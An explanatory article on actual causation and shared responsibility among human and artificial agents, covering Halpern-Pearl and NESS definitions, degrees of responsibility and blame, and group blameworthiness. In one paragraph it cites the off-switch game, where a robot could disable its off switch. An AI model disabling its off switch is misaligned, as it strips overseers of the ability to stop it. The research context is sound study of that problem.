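# Causation and shared responsibility among cooperating agents, human and artificial

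## What it means to attribute an outcome to several agents

When several agents act together, the outcome usually depends on more than one of them. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a company, a committee, a self-driving car or a computer program. Researchers on shared responsibility study which agents caused the outcome, how much each contributed, and who should be held responsible for it. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over these questions. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have also tried to write definitions exact enough to calculate with, partly because machines now take part in many joint decisions.

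### Two factories and a river

Two factories stand on the same river. The manager of each decides whether to release its waste into the water, without knowing what the other will do. In case A, the fish die only if both factories pollute. In case B, the waste from either factory is enough to kill them.

| Factory 1 | Factory 2 | Case A (both needed) | Case B (one is enough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pollutes | pollutes | fish die | fish die |
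| pollutes | holds back | fish live | fish die |
| holds back | pollutes | fish live | fish die |
| holds back | holds back | fish live | fish live |

Both factories pollute, and the fish die. Who is responsible?

In case A most people would probably answer "both", since either factory could have saved the fish by holding back its waste. But each manager can reply that their factory's waste alone would have killed nothing. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, take this version of the example from a 2016 book by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. They warn of a "circle of blame", in which each factory pollutes and then blames the other.

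In case B, the managers can reply instead that the fish would have died anyway. This is true of both factories, and anyone who accepts it from both has to conclude that nobody killed the fish. Yet each factory released enough waste to kill the fish by itself, which neither did in case A. So the factories in case B can seem less responsible than those in case A, because neither could have prevented the deaths alone, or more responsible, because each did all of the harm.

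Jiang and Naumov discuss a decision with the same structure as case B but higher stakes. In many US states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if the clemency board and the governor both support clemency, so one refusal is enough to block it. Suppose both refuse, and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent. One can argue that both are responsible because each refusal guaranteed the death. One can also argue that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, but then the answer depends on what "otherwise" means. The board could have voted the other way, just as a factory could have held back its waste, but it could not have saved the prisoner without the governor. Jiang and Naumov require that stronger power, a strategy that prevents the outcome whatever the others do (strategic responsibility), and by that standard neither party is responsible.

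Attributing an outcome to several agents is even harder when they contribute different amounts. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) describes one company that dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant and another that dumps 60. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both loads are needed. If it takes 50, either load is enough alone. If it takes 80, only the larger load is enough alone. Halpern wrote that he did not know whether the smaller polluter is a cause in this last case, where its waste made no difference, though the law would typically count it as a contributing cause.

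### Structural causal models

All these arguments depend on what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A structural causal model computes this using a set of variables and equations that describe how each variable depends on the others.

Some variables lie inside the model and some outside it. The inside (endogenous) variables are the ones that the equations explain, and the river needs three. X₁ is 1 if Factory 1 pollutes and 0 if it holds back, X₂ does the same for Factory 2, and D is 1 if the fish die and 0 if they live. The outside (exogenous) variables stand for everything that the modeler leaves unexplained. Here U₁ and U₂ sum up whatever leads each factory to its choice, such as the price of waste treatment. Each inside variable has one equation:

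- X₁ = U₁
- X₂ = U₂
- D = min(X₁, X₂) in case A
- D = max(X₁, X₂) in case B

The minimum is 1 only when both factories pollute (a logical "and"), and the maximum is 1 when at least one does (a logical "or"). The two cases differ only in that line.

A context assigns a value to each outside variable. In the context (1, 1), both factories pollute, and the equations give D = 1 in either case. Halpern restricts his definitions to models without loops, where the inside variables can be listed so that each depends only on the context and on variables earlier in the list. Each context then has exactly one solution.

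An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. The modeler replaces that variable's equation with the value and recomputes everything that depends on it. To see what would have happened if Factory 1 had not polluted, the modeler replaces X₁ = U₁ with X₁ = 0 and leaves the context unchanged, so Factory 2 still pollutes. In case A, D = min(0, 1) = 0 and the fish live. In case B, D = max(0, 1) = 1 and they die. A counterfactual is a claim about the recomputed solution. "If Factory 1 had not polluted, the fish would have lived" is usually written [X₁ ← 0](D = 0). It is true in case A and false in case B.

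Factory 1's pollution is therefore a but-for cause in case A, meaning that without it, and with everything else following its course, the outcome would not have happened. The same is true of Factory 2's pollution. In case B, no single act is a but-for cause, and only the double intervention [X₁ ← 0, X₂ ← 0] saves the fish. Courts rely on the but-for test, and its failure in cases like B is a main reason researchers have looked for a wider definition of an actual cause that also handles backup and surplus causes.

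The equations run in only one direction, so an intervention can change what lies downstream of it but not what lies upstream. Moving the fish to a clean pond in time is an intervention on D, and it leaves both factories polluting. But if Factory 2 copies Factory 1, so that its equation is X₂ = X₁, then setting X₁ to 0 stops both factories, and the fish live even in case B. Setting X₂ to 0 stops only Factory 2, and in case B the fish still die. Factory 1 has therefore become a but-for cause in case B and Factory 2 has not, although both released the same waste.

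To model groups, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) add a list of agents to the model and label each action variable with its agent in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*. If five committee members each vote yes or no, the model has five such variables.

The modeler still has to choose the variables. Chockler and Halpern point out in *Responsibility and Blame* that this choice may not be obvious, even though the equations usually are. Suppose, in case B, that Factory 1's waste comes down the river an hour early and the fish are dead by the time the rest arrives. Most people would then attribute the deaths to Factory 1 alone. A model with only X₁, X₂ and D can't represent this difference in timing, so it needs further variables to record whose waste killed the fish.

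Whether an agent could have prevented a harm also depends on how the harm is described. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) gives an example with three factories and three lakes. Each factory is connected to two of the lakes and must dump its waste into one of them. The fish in a lake die if two factories use it. Suppose two factories choose Lake B. If the harm is the death of the fish in Lake B, either of them could have prevented it by using its other lake. If the harm is the death of fish in any of the lakes, neither could have been sure of preventing it, because the other two factories always share a lake and could both have used it.

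### The questions inside "who is responsible?"

A causal model shows what depended on what, but people who ask who is responsible often want to know more. Their question can mean at least five things: who caused the outcome, who is to blame for it, who deserves credit for it, who must pay for it, and who must deal with it in future.

People can blame two polluters differently even when both played the same causal role. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) includes a version of case B in which two factories pollute a lake that supplies a village with drinking water. One factory makes internet-connected speakers. The other makes life-saving medicines, and its waste reaches the lake untreated only because a treatment plant has broken down. Both start production at the same time, and the village loses its water. Either factory's waste would have been enough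 to cause this. The equations would stay the same if the two factories were swapped, but I doubt many villagers would blame them equally.

Blame also depends on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose treatment kills a patient with high blood pressure through a side effect the doctor did not know about. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor may not be to blame unless he should have known about the side effect. Beckers's definition in *Moral responsibility for AI systems* requires both that the action caused the outcome and that the agent had some awareness of the action's possible moral consequences. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) compares formal approaches using three conditions set by the philosophers Braham and van Hees. The agent must be autonomous, act intentionally and be able to tell right from wrong; its action must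 be causally related to the outcome; and it must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. A factory may clearly meet the causal condition while the other two remain open to argument.

Credit is the counterpart of blame for good outcomes, but the answers about blame do not carry over to credit. Suppose both factories hold back and the fish live. In case A, where it takes two polluters to kill the fish, one factory's restraint would have been enough, so neither factory's restraint is a but-for cause of their survival. In case B, both factories had to hold back, so each one's restraint is a but-for cause. This reverses the result for harm, where each factory's pollution is a but-for cause in case A but not in case B.

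Rules about who pays for a harm do not measure how much each agent contributed to it. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle worth $100. The rocks hit it at the same moment, and either would have shattered it. Under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy is broke, rather than the $50 one might expect her to pay. When the agents are machines, the one who pays may not be any of the agents whose actions are in the model. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, at present, responsibility for what artificial agents do should likely pass to their owners and manufacturers.

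The questions so far have all been about something that has already happened. One can also ask who must ensure that the fish survive next year. A regulator that never released any waste may have that duty, and so may a factory that held back its waste. Dastani and Yazdanpanah note that models of responsibility can be used both before and after an event.

### Why AI research needs an answer

Cooperative AI research aims to build AI systems that can work with each other and with people towards jointly better outcomes. Developers who train such systems often give the whole team one reward and then have to determine how much each agent's action contributed to it, a problem known as credit assignment. In Case B, for example, the fish die whatever Factory 1 does as long as Factory 2 pollutes, so a reward that depends only on the fish gives Factory 1 no incentive to avoid polluting. Friedenberg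 and Halpern describe the same problem with 100 fishermen on a lake, where the fish die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each fisherman expects 10 others to overfish, so they all do, and each is right that his own catch made no difference. Friedenberg and Halpern consider a good account of group blame critical for designing autonomous agents that behave morally.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, is named for the aim of designing AI systems that reliably serve human preferences, even when the systems are uncertain what those preferences are. CHAI's *Our People* describes one of its results, the "off-switch game" of 2017, in which a person may want to turn off a robot that can disable its off switch. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his advisors showed that the robot is more likely to let the person turn it off if it is uncertain how much the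 outcomes are worth. A working switch also divides responsibility, because harm then requires both that the robot do something harmful and that the person leave it running. This is the structure of case A, with a machine in place of one factory. Whether the person is to blame depends on what they could see of the robot's plans.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) give a further reason in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They argue that AI agents acting with people or on their behalf will need some way to evaluate moral responsibility themselves when making choices. Jiang and Naumov focus instead on the people who design joint decisions. With surgical robots, self-driving cars and automated stockbrokers in mind, they want procedures that allow each participant, human or artificial, to be held individually accountable.

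### Where the formal work came from

Much of the work on this question goes back to 2001, when Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause based on structural equations. Under that definition, an act either is a cause or is not. Hana Chockler and Halpern found this too coarse. When a candidate wins 11–0, every vote for the winner is a cause of the victory, just as in a 6–5 win, but each voter in the landslide seems less responsible. In work of 2003–04, they proposed a degree of responsibility. The more votes that would have to change before a voter's own became decisive, the lower that voter's degree of responsibility. They also proposed a degree of blame, which accounts for what the agent believed. They deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, and said that moral judgment would need both.

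Halpern addressed the moral side in *Moral Responsibility, Blameworthiness, and Intention* (2017), a talk in a University of Toronto series on the ethics of AI. He observed in the abstract that surprisingly few of the many books and papers on these concepts defined them formally, though AI agents would need formal definitions to apply them. In a 2018 paper, he and Max Kleiman-Weiner defined intention and blameworthiness formally. Under their definition, an agent's blameworthiness for an outcome depends on how far the agent believed it could have made the outcome less likely and at what cost (CHAI, *Joseph Halpern Publishes “Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility”*, 2018).

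The definition worked badly for groups. It assigns almost no blame to each of the 100 fishermen, because each correctly thought the fish were doomed. In response, Friedenberg and Halpern proposed in 2019 a measure of blame for the whole group, based on what its members could have achieved by coordinating, and a rule for dividing that blame among them.

A separate, newer line of work starts from what each agent or coalition was able to bring about. Dastani and Yazdanpanah trace it to a 2013 paper by Bulling and Dastani. They contrast it with the work of Chockler and Halpern, who start from a chain of events and look for the ones on which the outcome depended. Jiang and Naumov's verdict on the clemency board and the governor comes from the newer approach.

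## When one agent's act counts as a cause, and to what degree

The but-for test goes back at least to David Hume in 1748. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. As case B of the river showed, it fails when more agents act than the outcome requires. It also fails in an election that a candidate wins 11–0. If any one voter had switched sides, the candidate would still have won 10–1, so by the but-for test nobody's vote caused the victory.

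The test also fails when one act brings about the outcome before another can, which philosophers call preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, but this time Suzy's rock gets there first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw is not a but-for cause. Yet most people would say that Suzy, not Billy, broke the bottle. A better definition must therefore count both factories as causes in case B, but only Suzy here.

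### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl kept the but-for test but applied it under a contingency, which is a supposed change in something other than the act. Factory 1's pollution made no difference as things stood, but it would have made one if Factory 2 had held back. Some contingencies must be excluded, because otherwise Billy would count as a cause if we supposed that Suzy had stayed at home.

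In the 2001 version, which Chockler and Halpern use, an act X = x is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given model and context, if three conditions hold:

1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. The modeler can divide the inside variables into two groups, Z and W, and find a setting w for the variables in W that passes two tests. Z contains X and whatever lies on the path from the act to the outcome, and W contains the rest.
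   - (a) With W set to w and X changed to some other value, the outcome does not happen.
   - (b) With W set to w and X at its actual value, the outcome does happen, even if any of the variables in Z return to their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the act meets the first two conditions.

The third condition excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit match caused a forest fire, dropping a lit match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

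We can show that Factory 1 is a cause in case B by putting X₂ in W and setting it to 0. Then [X₁ ← 0, X₂ ← 0](D = 0) holds, which passes test (a), and [X₁ ← 1, X₂ ← 0](D = 1) holds, which passes test (b). The same argument works for Factory 2. If five voters in the 11–0 election switch sides, the count becomes 6–5 and each of the six remaining votes is decisive, so every vote is a cause. But-for causes always qualify, because the modeler can leave W empty.

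### The rocks in two models

The simplest model of the rock-throwing story has three variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with BS = max(ST, BT). This is the equation from case B with the variables renamed, so both throws are causes in this model. That would be right if the rocks had hit the bottle together, but Suzy's hit first.

A finer model adds SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) and BH (Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact):

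- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise BH = 0
- BS = max(SH, BH)

Both children throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. Suzy's throw is still a cause, under the contingency that Billy doesn't throw. For Billy's throw, the natural contingency is that Suzy doesn't throw. This passes test (a), since the bottle stays whole if neither child throws. But BH lies on the path from Billy's throw to the bottle, and test (b) requires the bottle to shatter even when BH is set back to its actual value, 0. The bottle doesn't shatter in that case, because neither rock hits it. No other choice of Z and W works either, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

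Billy's throw is therefore a cause in one model of the story and not in the other. Halpern concludes that a model of preemption needs a variable whose value depends on which act produced the outcome. He compares this to evidence in court, where a lawyer might prove who fired a bullet by showing which side it entered from.

### The modified definition

Under the 2001 version, some acts that had no effect counted as causes. Suppose a prisoner can die in two ways: B fires a gun that A has loaded for him, or C acts alone with a gun of his own. A loads the gun, but B never fires it, and C kills the prisoner. A's loading still counts as a cause of death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. In 2005, Halpern and Pearl fixed this by requiring test (b) to hold even if only some of the supposed changes take place. If neither C nor B shoots, the prisoner lives even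 though A loaded the gun, so A's act is no longer a cause.

Halpern simplified the definition in 2015. The modeler may now change only the act, and may freeze other variables only at the values they actually had. This makes test (b) unnecessary, because it would only describe what actually happened. Suzy's throw is a cause because, with BH frozen at 0 (Billy's rock did not hit), the bottle would have stayed whole without her throw. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle would have shattered without it whichever variables were frozen.

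The change also removes some odd results about votes. Suppose A beats B by 17–2. Under the older definitions, only the votes for A are causes of A's victory. But if there is a third candidate, C, who gets no votes, the votes for B also become causes of A's victory. Suppose eight of A's voters had chosen C, giving A nine votes, B two and C eight. If one of B's voters then moved to C, A and C would tie, so that voter's choice of B keeps A in front. The 2015 definition rules out this contingency because nobody actually voted for C.

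Under the new definition, though, neither factory in case B is a cause by itself, because saving the fish requires changing both X₁ and X₂. The cause is the pair of acts, and each factory's pollution is only part of it. In the 11–0 election, any six votes together are a cause. Halpern proved that every part of a cause under the new definition is a cause under both older ones, and he treats these parts as filling the role that causes had before. The new definition also distinguishes case B from case A, where each factory is a cause by itself.

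### The NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright, building on Hart and Honoré, addressed the failures of the but-for test by proposing that a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). The set must consist of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome, but would not be enough without the condition in question. Under this test, Factory 1's pollution is a cause in case B because the set containing only that pollution is sufficient and the empty set is not. Each vote in the 11–0 election is also a cause, because any six votes are sufficient and any five of them are not.

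Halpern objects that Wright never defines "sufficient". In one example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for her death, so on Wright's account Claire seems to have caused it. Wright replies that the set of sufficient conditions must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison would have taken effect, and she was not. Halpern answers that this condition adds nothing to sufficiency, since Pamela dies whether or not she is alive at that moment.

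Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, supplies the missing definition using structural equations. A condition is a direct cause if it is a necessary member of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect within a single equation. Other causes are linked to the effect by a chain of direct causes. Suzy's throw causes her rock to hit the bottle, which causes the bottle to break. Billy's throw is not a cause of the breaking because his rock never hits. A model of the tea that includes a variable for the poison taking effect has the same structure, so Claire's act is not a cause either.

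| Act | But-for test | Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Modified, 2015 | NESS, as Beckers defines it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factory's pollution, case A | cause | cause | cause | cause |
| One factory's pollution, case B | not a cause | cause | part of a cause | cause |
| One vote at 11–0 | not a cause | cause | part of a cause | cause |
| Suzy's throw, finer model | not a cause | cause | cause | cause |
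| Billy's throw, finer model | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |

If Billy throws and Suzy does not, the NESS test counts her not throwing as a cause of the broken bottle, because it lets his rock hit. Beckers considers this unacceptable. His Counterfactual NESS definition adds that the opposite act must not bring about the same outcome along the same path or part of it. Suzy's not throwing no longer counts as a cause, because the path from it to the broken bottle includes whether her rock hits, and her throwing would have broken the bottle through that same part of the path.

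The rival tests often agree in practice. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe a system for identifying which AI agents, robots or people in a team were responsible for an accident. It first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, then applies the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to the rest. They prove that this procedure matches the NESS test in monotone models (roughly, those where adding a harmful command can never prevent the harm), which include both river cases.

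### The search for a single definition

Researchers still disagree about which definition of actual causation is right. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls a universal mathematical definition elusive and notes that some authors now argue for accepting several. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because the main evidence is people's intuitions about examples. Halpern wrote in 2015 that he knew of no convincing way to argue that a definition is "right", and that the best one could hope for was to show that it was useful.

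Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, shows how unsteady that evidence can be. The philosophers Andreas and Günther have published seven definitions of actual causation and sorted them into three supposedly competing kinds:

- A counterfactual definition removes the act and asks whether the outcome disappears.
- A factual definition leaves both the act and the outcome open, adds the act, and asks whether the outcome follows.
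- A regularity definition asks whether the act belongs to a minimal set of actual conditions that suffices for the outcome under the laws.

Beckers proves that their newest factual definition is equivalent to one of their regularity definitions and can be rewritten as a counterfactual one. He also finds that they changed their minds about what separates preemption from a mere switch between two routes to the same result. Yet they had used how intuitive their verdicts on these examples were as evidence for their definitions.

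Some recent work tries to rely less on examples. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) derives a definition from how judgments of causation can help in learning a causal model, though it still tests the result against the standard examples. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) uses a modified but-for test to justify its definition in the narrower setting of quantities that change continuously. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) argues that a definition very close to the plain but-for test can work if the formal language describes actions in more detail. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) instead extends the Halpern-Pearl approach to other formal accounts of counterfactuals.

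In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) prove that a group's actions are a cause, under the modified definition, exactly when the group had a strategy to avoid the outcome while everyone else acted as the model prescribes. In case B, the two factories had such a strategy together, but neither had one alone. Strategic responsibility requires more, because the group's strategy must avoid the outcome whatever the others do.

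These disputes matter less for shared responsibility than their number suggests. When several agents act at once and fewer would have been enough, each has a causal role under every definition in the table except the but-for test. The harder disagreements are about backups, switches and failures to act.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 0 if the act is not a cause, and otherwise as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the act becomes decisive. A vote for the winner therefore has degree 1 in a 6–5 election and 1/6 in an 11–0 election, where five other votes would have to change first.

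| Situation | Changes needed (k) | Degree for each cause | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, both factories pollute | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Case B, both factories pollute | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Election won 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Election won 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |

The degrees in case B add up to 1 by coincidence. As Du and Chen note, a degree of responsibility is not a share of the outcome. It can't be used to divide costs, since two polluters with degree 1 would each owe the full amount. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have degree 1, though the second can fairly say that 99 others voted the same way.

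Engineers want to know how critical a component is. A component with a criticality of 1 can bring down the system by itself, while a criticality of 1/3 means the system can survive two failures at once.

In the rock-throwing story, Suzy's degree depends on which contingencies the modeler allows. In the finer model, BH is already 0, so her throw is decisive without any other change, and her degree is 1. But this requires allowing a situation in which Billy throws with perfect aim and still misses. If the modeler forbids that, Billy's throw has to change instead, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. Du and Chen avoid this choice by defining the degree as 1 divided by the sum of the number of acts in the cause and the number of variables held fixed. Their formula gives Suzy 1/2, for one throw and one variable held fixed. It also gives each factory in case B 1/2, for two acts and no variables held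 fixed.

The formula also does not account for how many different changes would make an act decisive. Halpern imagines one voter who controls eight votes and another who controls three, both supporting the winner. If the first voter can split the eight votes, the second has degree 1/2, because a 4–4 split would make the three votes decisive. The second voter would still have degree 1/2 with one vote if the first had 1,000. Halpern suggests instead counting the other ways the first voter could have voted. Three of the eight make the second voter decisive, which gives a degree of 3/8. He cites experiments suggesting that people consider both how few changes would make an act decisive and how many ways there are to make it so.

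### Degree of blame

Calculating an act's degree of responsibility requires knowing the facts. An agent's degree of blame depends instead on its epistemic state, meaning the situations it considers possible before acting and the probability it gives to each. The degree of blame is the average of the act's degrees of responsibility across those situations, weighted by their probabilities.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One has live bullets, the others have blanks, and none of them knows who has which. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. But each gave himself a 1 in 10 chance of having the live bullets, so each has degree of blame 1/10. If a marksman with blanks had been certain that his bullets were live, his degree of blame would be 1 and his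 degree of responsibility 0.

Uncertainty can reverse the comparison between the two river cases. Suppose Factory 1's manager thinks there is an even chance that Factory 2 will pollute. In case A, Factory 1's degree of responsibility for polluting is 1 if Factory 2 also pollutes and 0 if it does not, so the manager's degree of blame is 1/2. In case B, the degree of responsibility is 1/2 if Factory 2 pollutes and 1 if it does not, so the degree of blame is 3/4. The manager is more to blame in case B, even though the degree of responsibility is higher in case A once both factories have polluted. This may be why people have conflicting intuitions about which factories did worse.

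The degree of blame also depends on whether one assesses it before or after the outcome is known. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a farmer sprays insecticide, which raises a neighbor's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbor $300, so the expected harm from spraying is $30. If the neighbor then catches a cold, there is a 2/3 chance that it would have happened without the spraying, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3 and the farmer's share of the damage is $100. Different legal theories have used what the agent believed beforehand, what it should have believed, or what it believes afterwards. The definition works with any of these, but whoever applies it must choose one.

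### Who chooses the model

All of these verdicts depend on the model, and therefore on whoever builds it. In one legal example, similar to the river with unequal polluters, one defendant releases 15 units of effluent and another releases 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. If the first defendant could only release everything or nothing, the second is not a cause under the 2005 definition. If the first could have released 4 units, the second is a cause, because 4 and 13 together exceed 14. Halpern thinks the model should reflect the options the first defendant really had, such as whether it had a valve or only an on-off switch. Even so, whether the second defendant counts as a cause depends on the first defendant's equipment.

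A deeper problem is that the same equations can describe stories that people judge differently. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The victim survives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard adds the antidote, so the equation has the same "or" as in case B. The older definitions therefore count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, just as they count Factory 1's waste as a cause of the fish dying, but most people would deny that the antidote did anything.

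In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern responded by adding information about what is normal. In his later version with Christopher Hitchcock, a contingency counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Poisoning coffee is not normal, so the contingency in which the antidote would matter does not count. The 2015 definition partly solves the problem without this addition, since the antidote alone is no longer a cause, though it is still part of one. But rankings of normality give the modeler even more freedom. Halpern admits that a modeler can defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual situation as more normal than every situation the claim relies on.

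He replies first that statistics, moral rules, conventions and laws limit which rankings a modeler can defend. He also considers dependence on a model an advantage. When a drunk 18-year-old dies in a car crash, a road engineer may focus on the sharp curve and a politician on the legal drinking age, and both may learn something useful. People who disagree about a cause can then argue over which model better describes the world, as lawyers already do.

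These replies are convincing when both sides can inspect the model and propose another, but weaker when one interested party builds it. Du and Chen reduce the builder's freedom to choose variables by taking them from a signed record of the messages between agents, and by adding one for each required intervention that nobody made, such as an order to halt. Someone still has to decide in advance which interventions are required.

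### What the degree leaves out, and what it costs

An agent's degree of responsibility depends only on the easiest way to make its act decisive. Triantafyllou and Singla (2022) argue in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that it should also depend on how many actual causes the agent takes part in. Suppose a large factory's waste is enough to kill the fish, two small factories' waste is enough only when combined, and all three pollute. The fish would survive only if the large factory and at least one small one acted differently. The modified definition therefore gives two causes, each made up of the large factory and one small factory. All three factories have degree 1/2, even though the large one is part of both causes and each small one is part of only one.

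Counting causes would separate them, but an agent might then change the number of causes it belongs to by splitting one command into several messages. Du and Chen give each agent only its highest grade and treat messages that one agent issued jointly as a unit, so splitting a command makes no difference. Triantafyllou and Singla also want a method to consider whether agents can manipulate their own degree of responsibility.

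The calculation can also be very slow. Under the modified definition, deciding whether a single act is a cause is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed set of variables to freeze, but no known method always finds one quickly. With 30 other variables, there are about a billion sets to try. The 2001 definition is harder in general, because test (b) adds a check for every subset of the variables in Z. Finding the degree of responsibility requires answering several such questions to narrow down k, and finding the degree of blame requires repeating that work for every situation the agent considered possible.

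These are worst cases, and symmetry often makes the answer easy to compute, as in the elections. Du and Chen first cut the model down to the messages that could have led to the accident, then search all of what remains. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible changes and concentrates on the promising ones. Any search that stops early may miss the smallest change that makes an act decisive, and so underestimate the agent's degree of responsibility.

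## Blameworthiness of one agent and of a group

People can cause a harm without deserving blame for it, as with the doctor who could not have known about his drug's side effect. Beckers gives another example, a train conductor whose train hits a car that crossed the line illegally.

Foreseeing the harm is not enough for blame either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Bob can save Tom's life only by giving up his own. Bob does nothing, and Tom dies. Bob knew what would happen and could have prevented it, yet most people would not blame him, because saving Tom required too great a sacrifice. Chockler and Halpern's definition of degree of blame accounts for what Bob believed, but not for what he would have had to sacrifice.

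### Blameworthiness of a single agent

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure compares the action that the agent took, a, with an alternative, a′. It has three ingredients:

- The drop in probability, δ, is how much less likely the outcome φ would have been under a′. The probabilities come from the agent's epistemic state before acting, so δ = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′)).
- The cost of an action, c(a), covers things like effort, time, emotional strain and danger. Only the extra cost of the alternative matters, which is max(c(a′) − c(a), 0).
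- The number N sets how much weight costs receive. It must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less costs count.

The agent's blameworthiness relative to a′ is then

δ × (N − extra cost) / N

and its blameworthiness for the outcome is the highest value that any alternative gives. For Bob, δ is 1, because Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing and certain to live if Bob sacrificed himself. If dying has a cost of 95 and N is 100, Bob's blameworthiness is 1 × 5/100, or 0.05. If N is 1,000, it is 0.905.

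N can also change which alternative the agent should have chosen. Suppose a factory expects its waste to kill the fish with probability 0.9. A filter would cost 50 and reduce the probability to 0.1. Releasing the waste slowly would cost 10 and reduce it to 0.5. With N at 100, the filter gives 0.8 × 50/100 = 0.4 and the slow release gives 0.4 × 90/100 = 0.36, so the factory's blameworthiness is 0.4, for not fitting the filter. With N at 60, the filter gives 0.13 and the slow release gives 0.33, so the factory is to blame mainly for not releasing the waste slowly.

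Blameworthiness always concerns a particular outcome. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die unless the agent pulls a lever. If the agent pulls it, five of them will still die, but the sixth person's chance of dying falls to 0.2. If the agent gives up nothing by pulling the lever, an agent who doesn't pull it has blameworthiness 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

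The measure also depends only on what the agent believed beforehand, so a factory that expects to kill the fish is just as blameworthy if the fish happen to survive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation and intention as separate parts of moral responsibility. By their account, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one is fully blameworthy for the one death, even though the aim was to save the five, so the degree of blameworthiness is not a judgment of the whole act.

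Praise needs a different formula. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, the formula for blame would give Bob a score of 1 for Tom's survival, because Bob could have shot Tom. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure praise against a default action, usually doing nothing. They give more praise for acts that require a greater sacrifice and none for outcomes that the agent did not intend.

### Two factories and a hundred fishermen

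Suppose each factory manager is sure the other factory will pollute, and holding back costs nothing. In case A, it takes both factories to kill the fish, so by holding back, either manager would lower the probability that the fish die from 1 to 0. Each manager's blameworthiness is therefore 1. In case B, one factory is enough to kill the fish, so they die even if one manager holds back, and each manager's blameworthiness is 0.

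If the manager is less sure and gives the other factory a probability p of polluting, blameworthiness is p in case A and 1 − p in case B. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame gives the same result in case A but a higher one in case B whenever p is above 0:

| Chance that the other factory pollutes | Blameworthiness, case A | Blameworthiness, case B | Degree of blame, case A | Degree of blame, case B |
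|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the example of an election to defend a blameworthiness of 0. Jones votes for Smith, and the army will install Smith if he loses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think it would be reasonable to say that Jones has blameworthiness 0 for Smith's victory if the army were certain to succeed. But they add that nobody could be certain of that, so Jones still has some blameworthiness.

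This reply helps little when many agents act together, because a small doubt leaves only a small amount of blame. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, the fish die out if at least 10 of 100 fishermen overfish, and each fisherman overfishes because he thinks it very likely that at least 10 others will.

One fisherman's choice matters only if exactly nine of the other 99 overfish, and his δ is the probability he assigns to that case. If he thinks each of the others will overfish with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, his δ is negligible. If he thinks each will overfish with probability 0.2, his δ is still only about 0.002, whereas an equal share of the blame would be 0.01.

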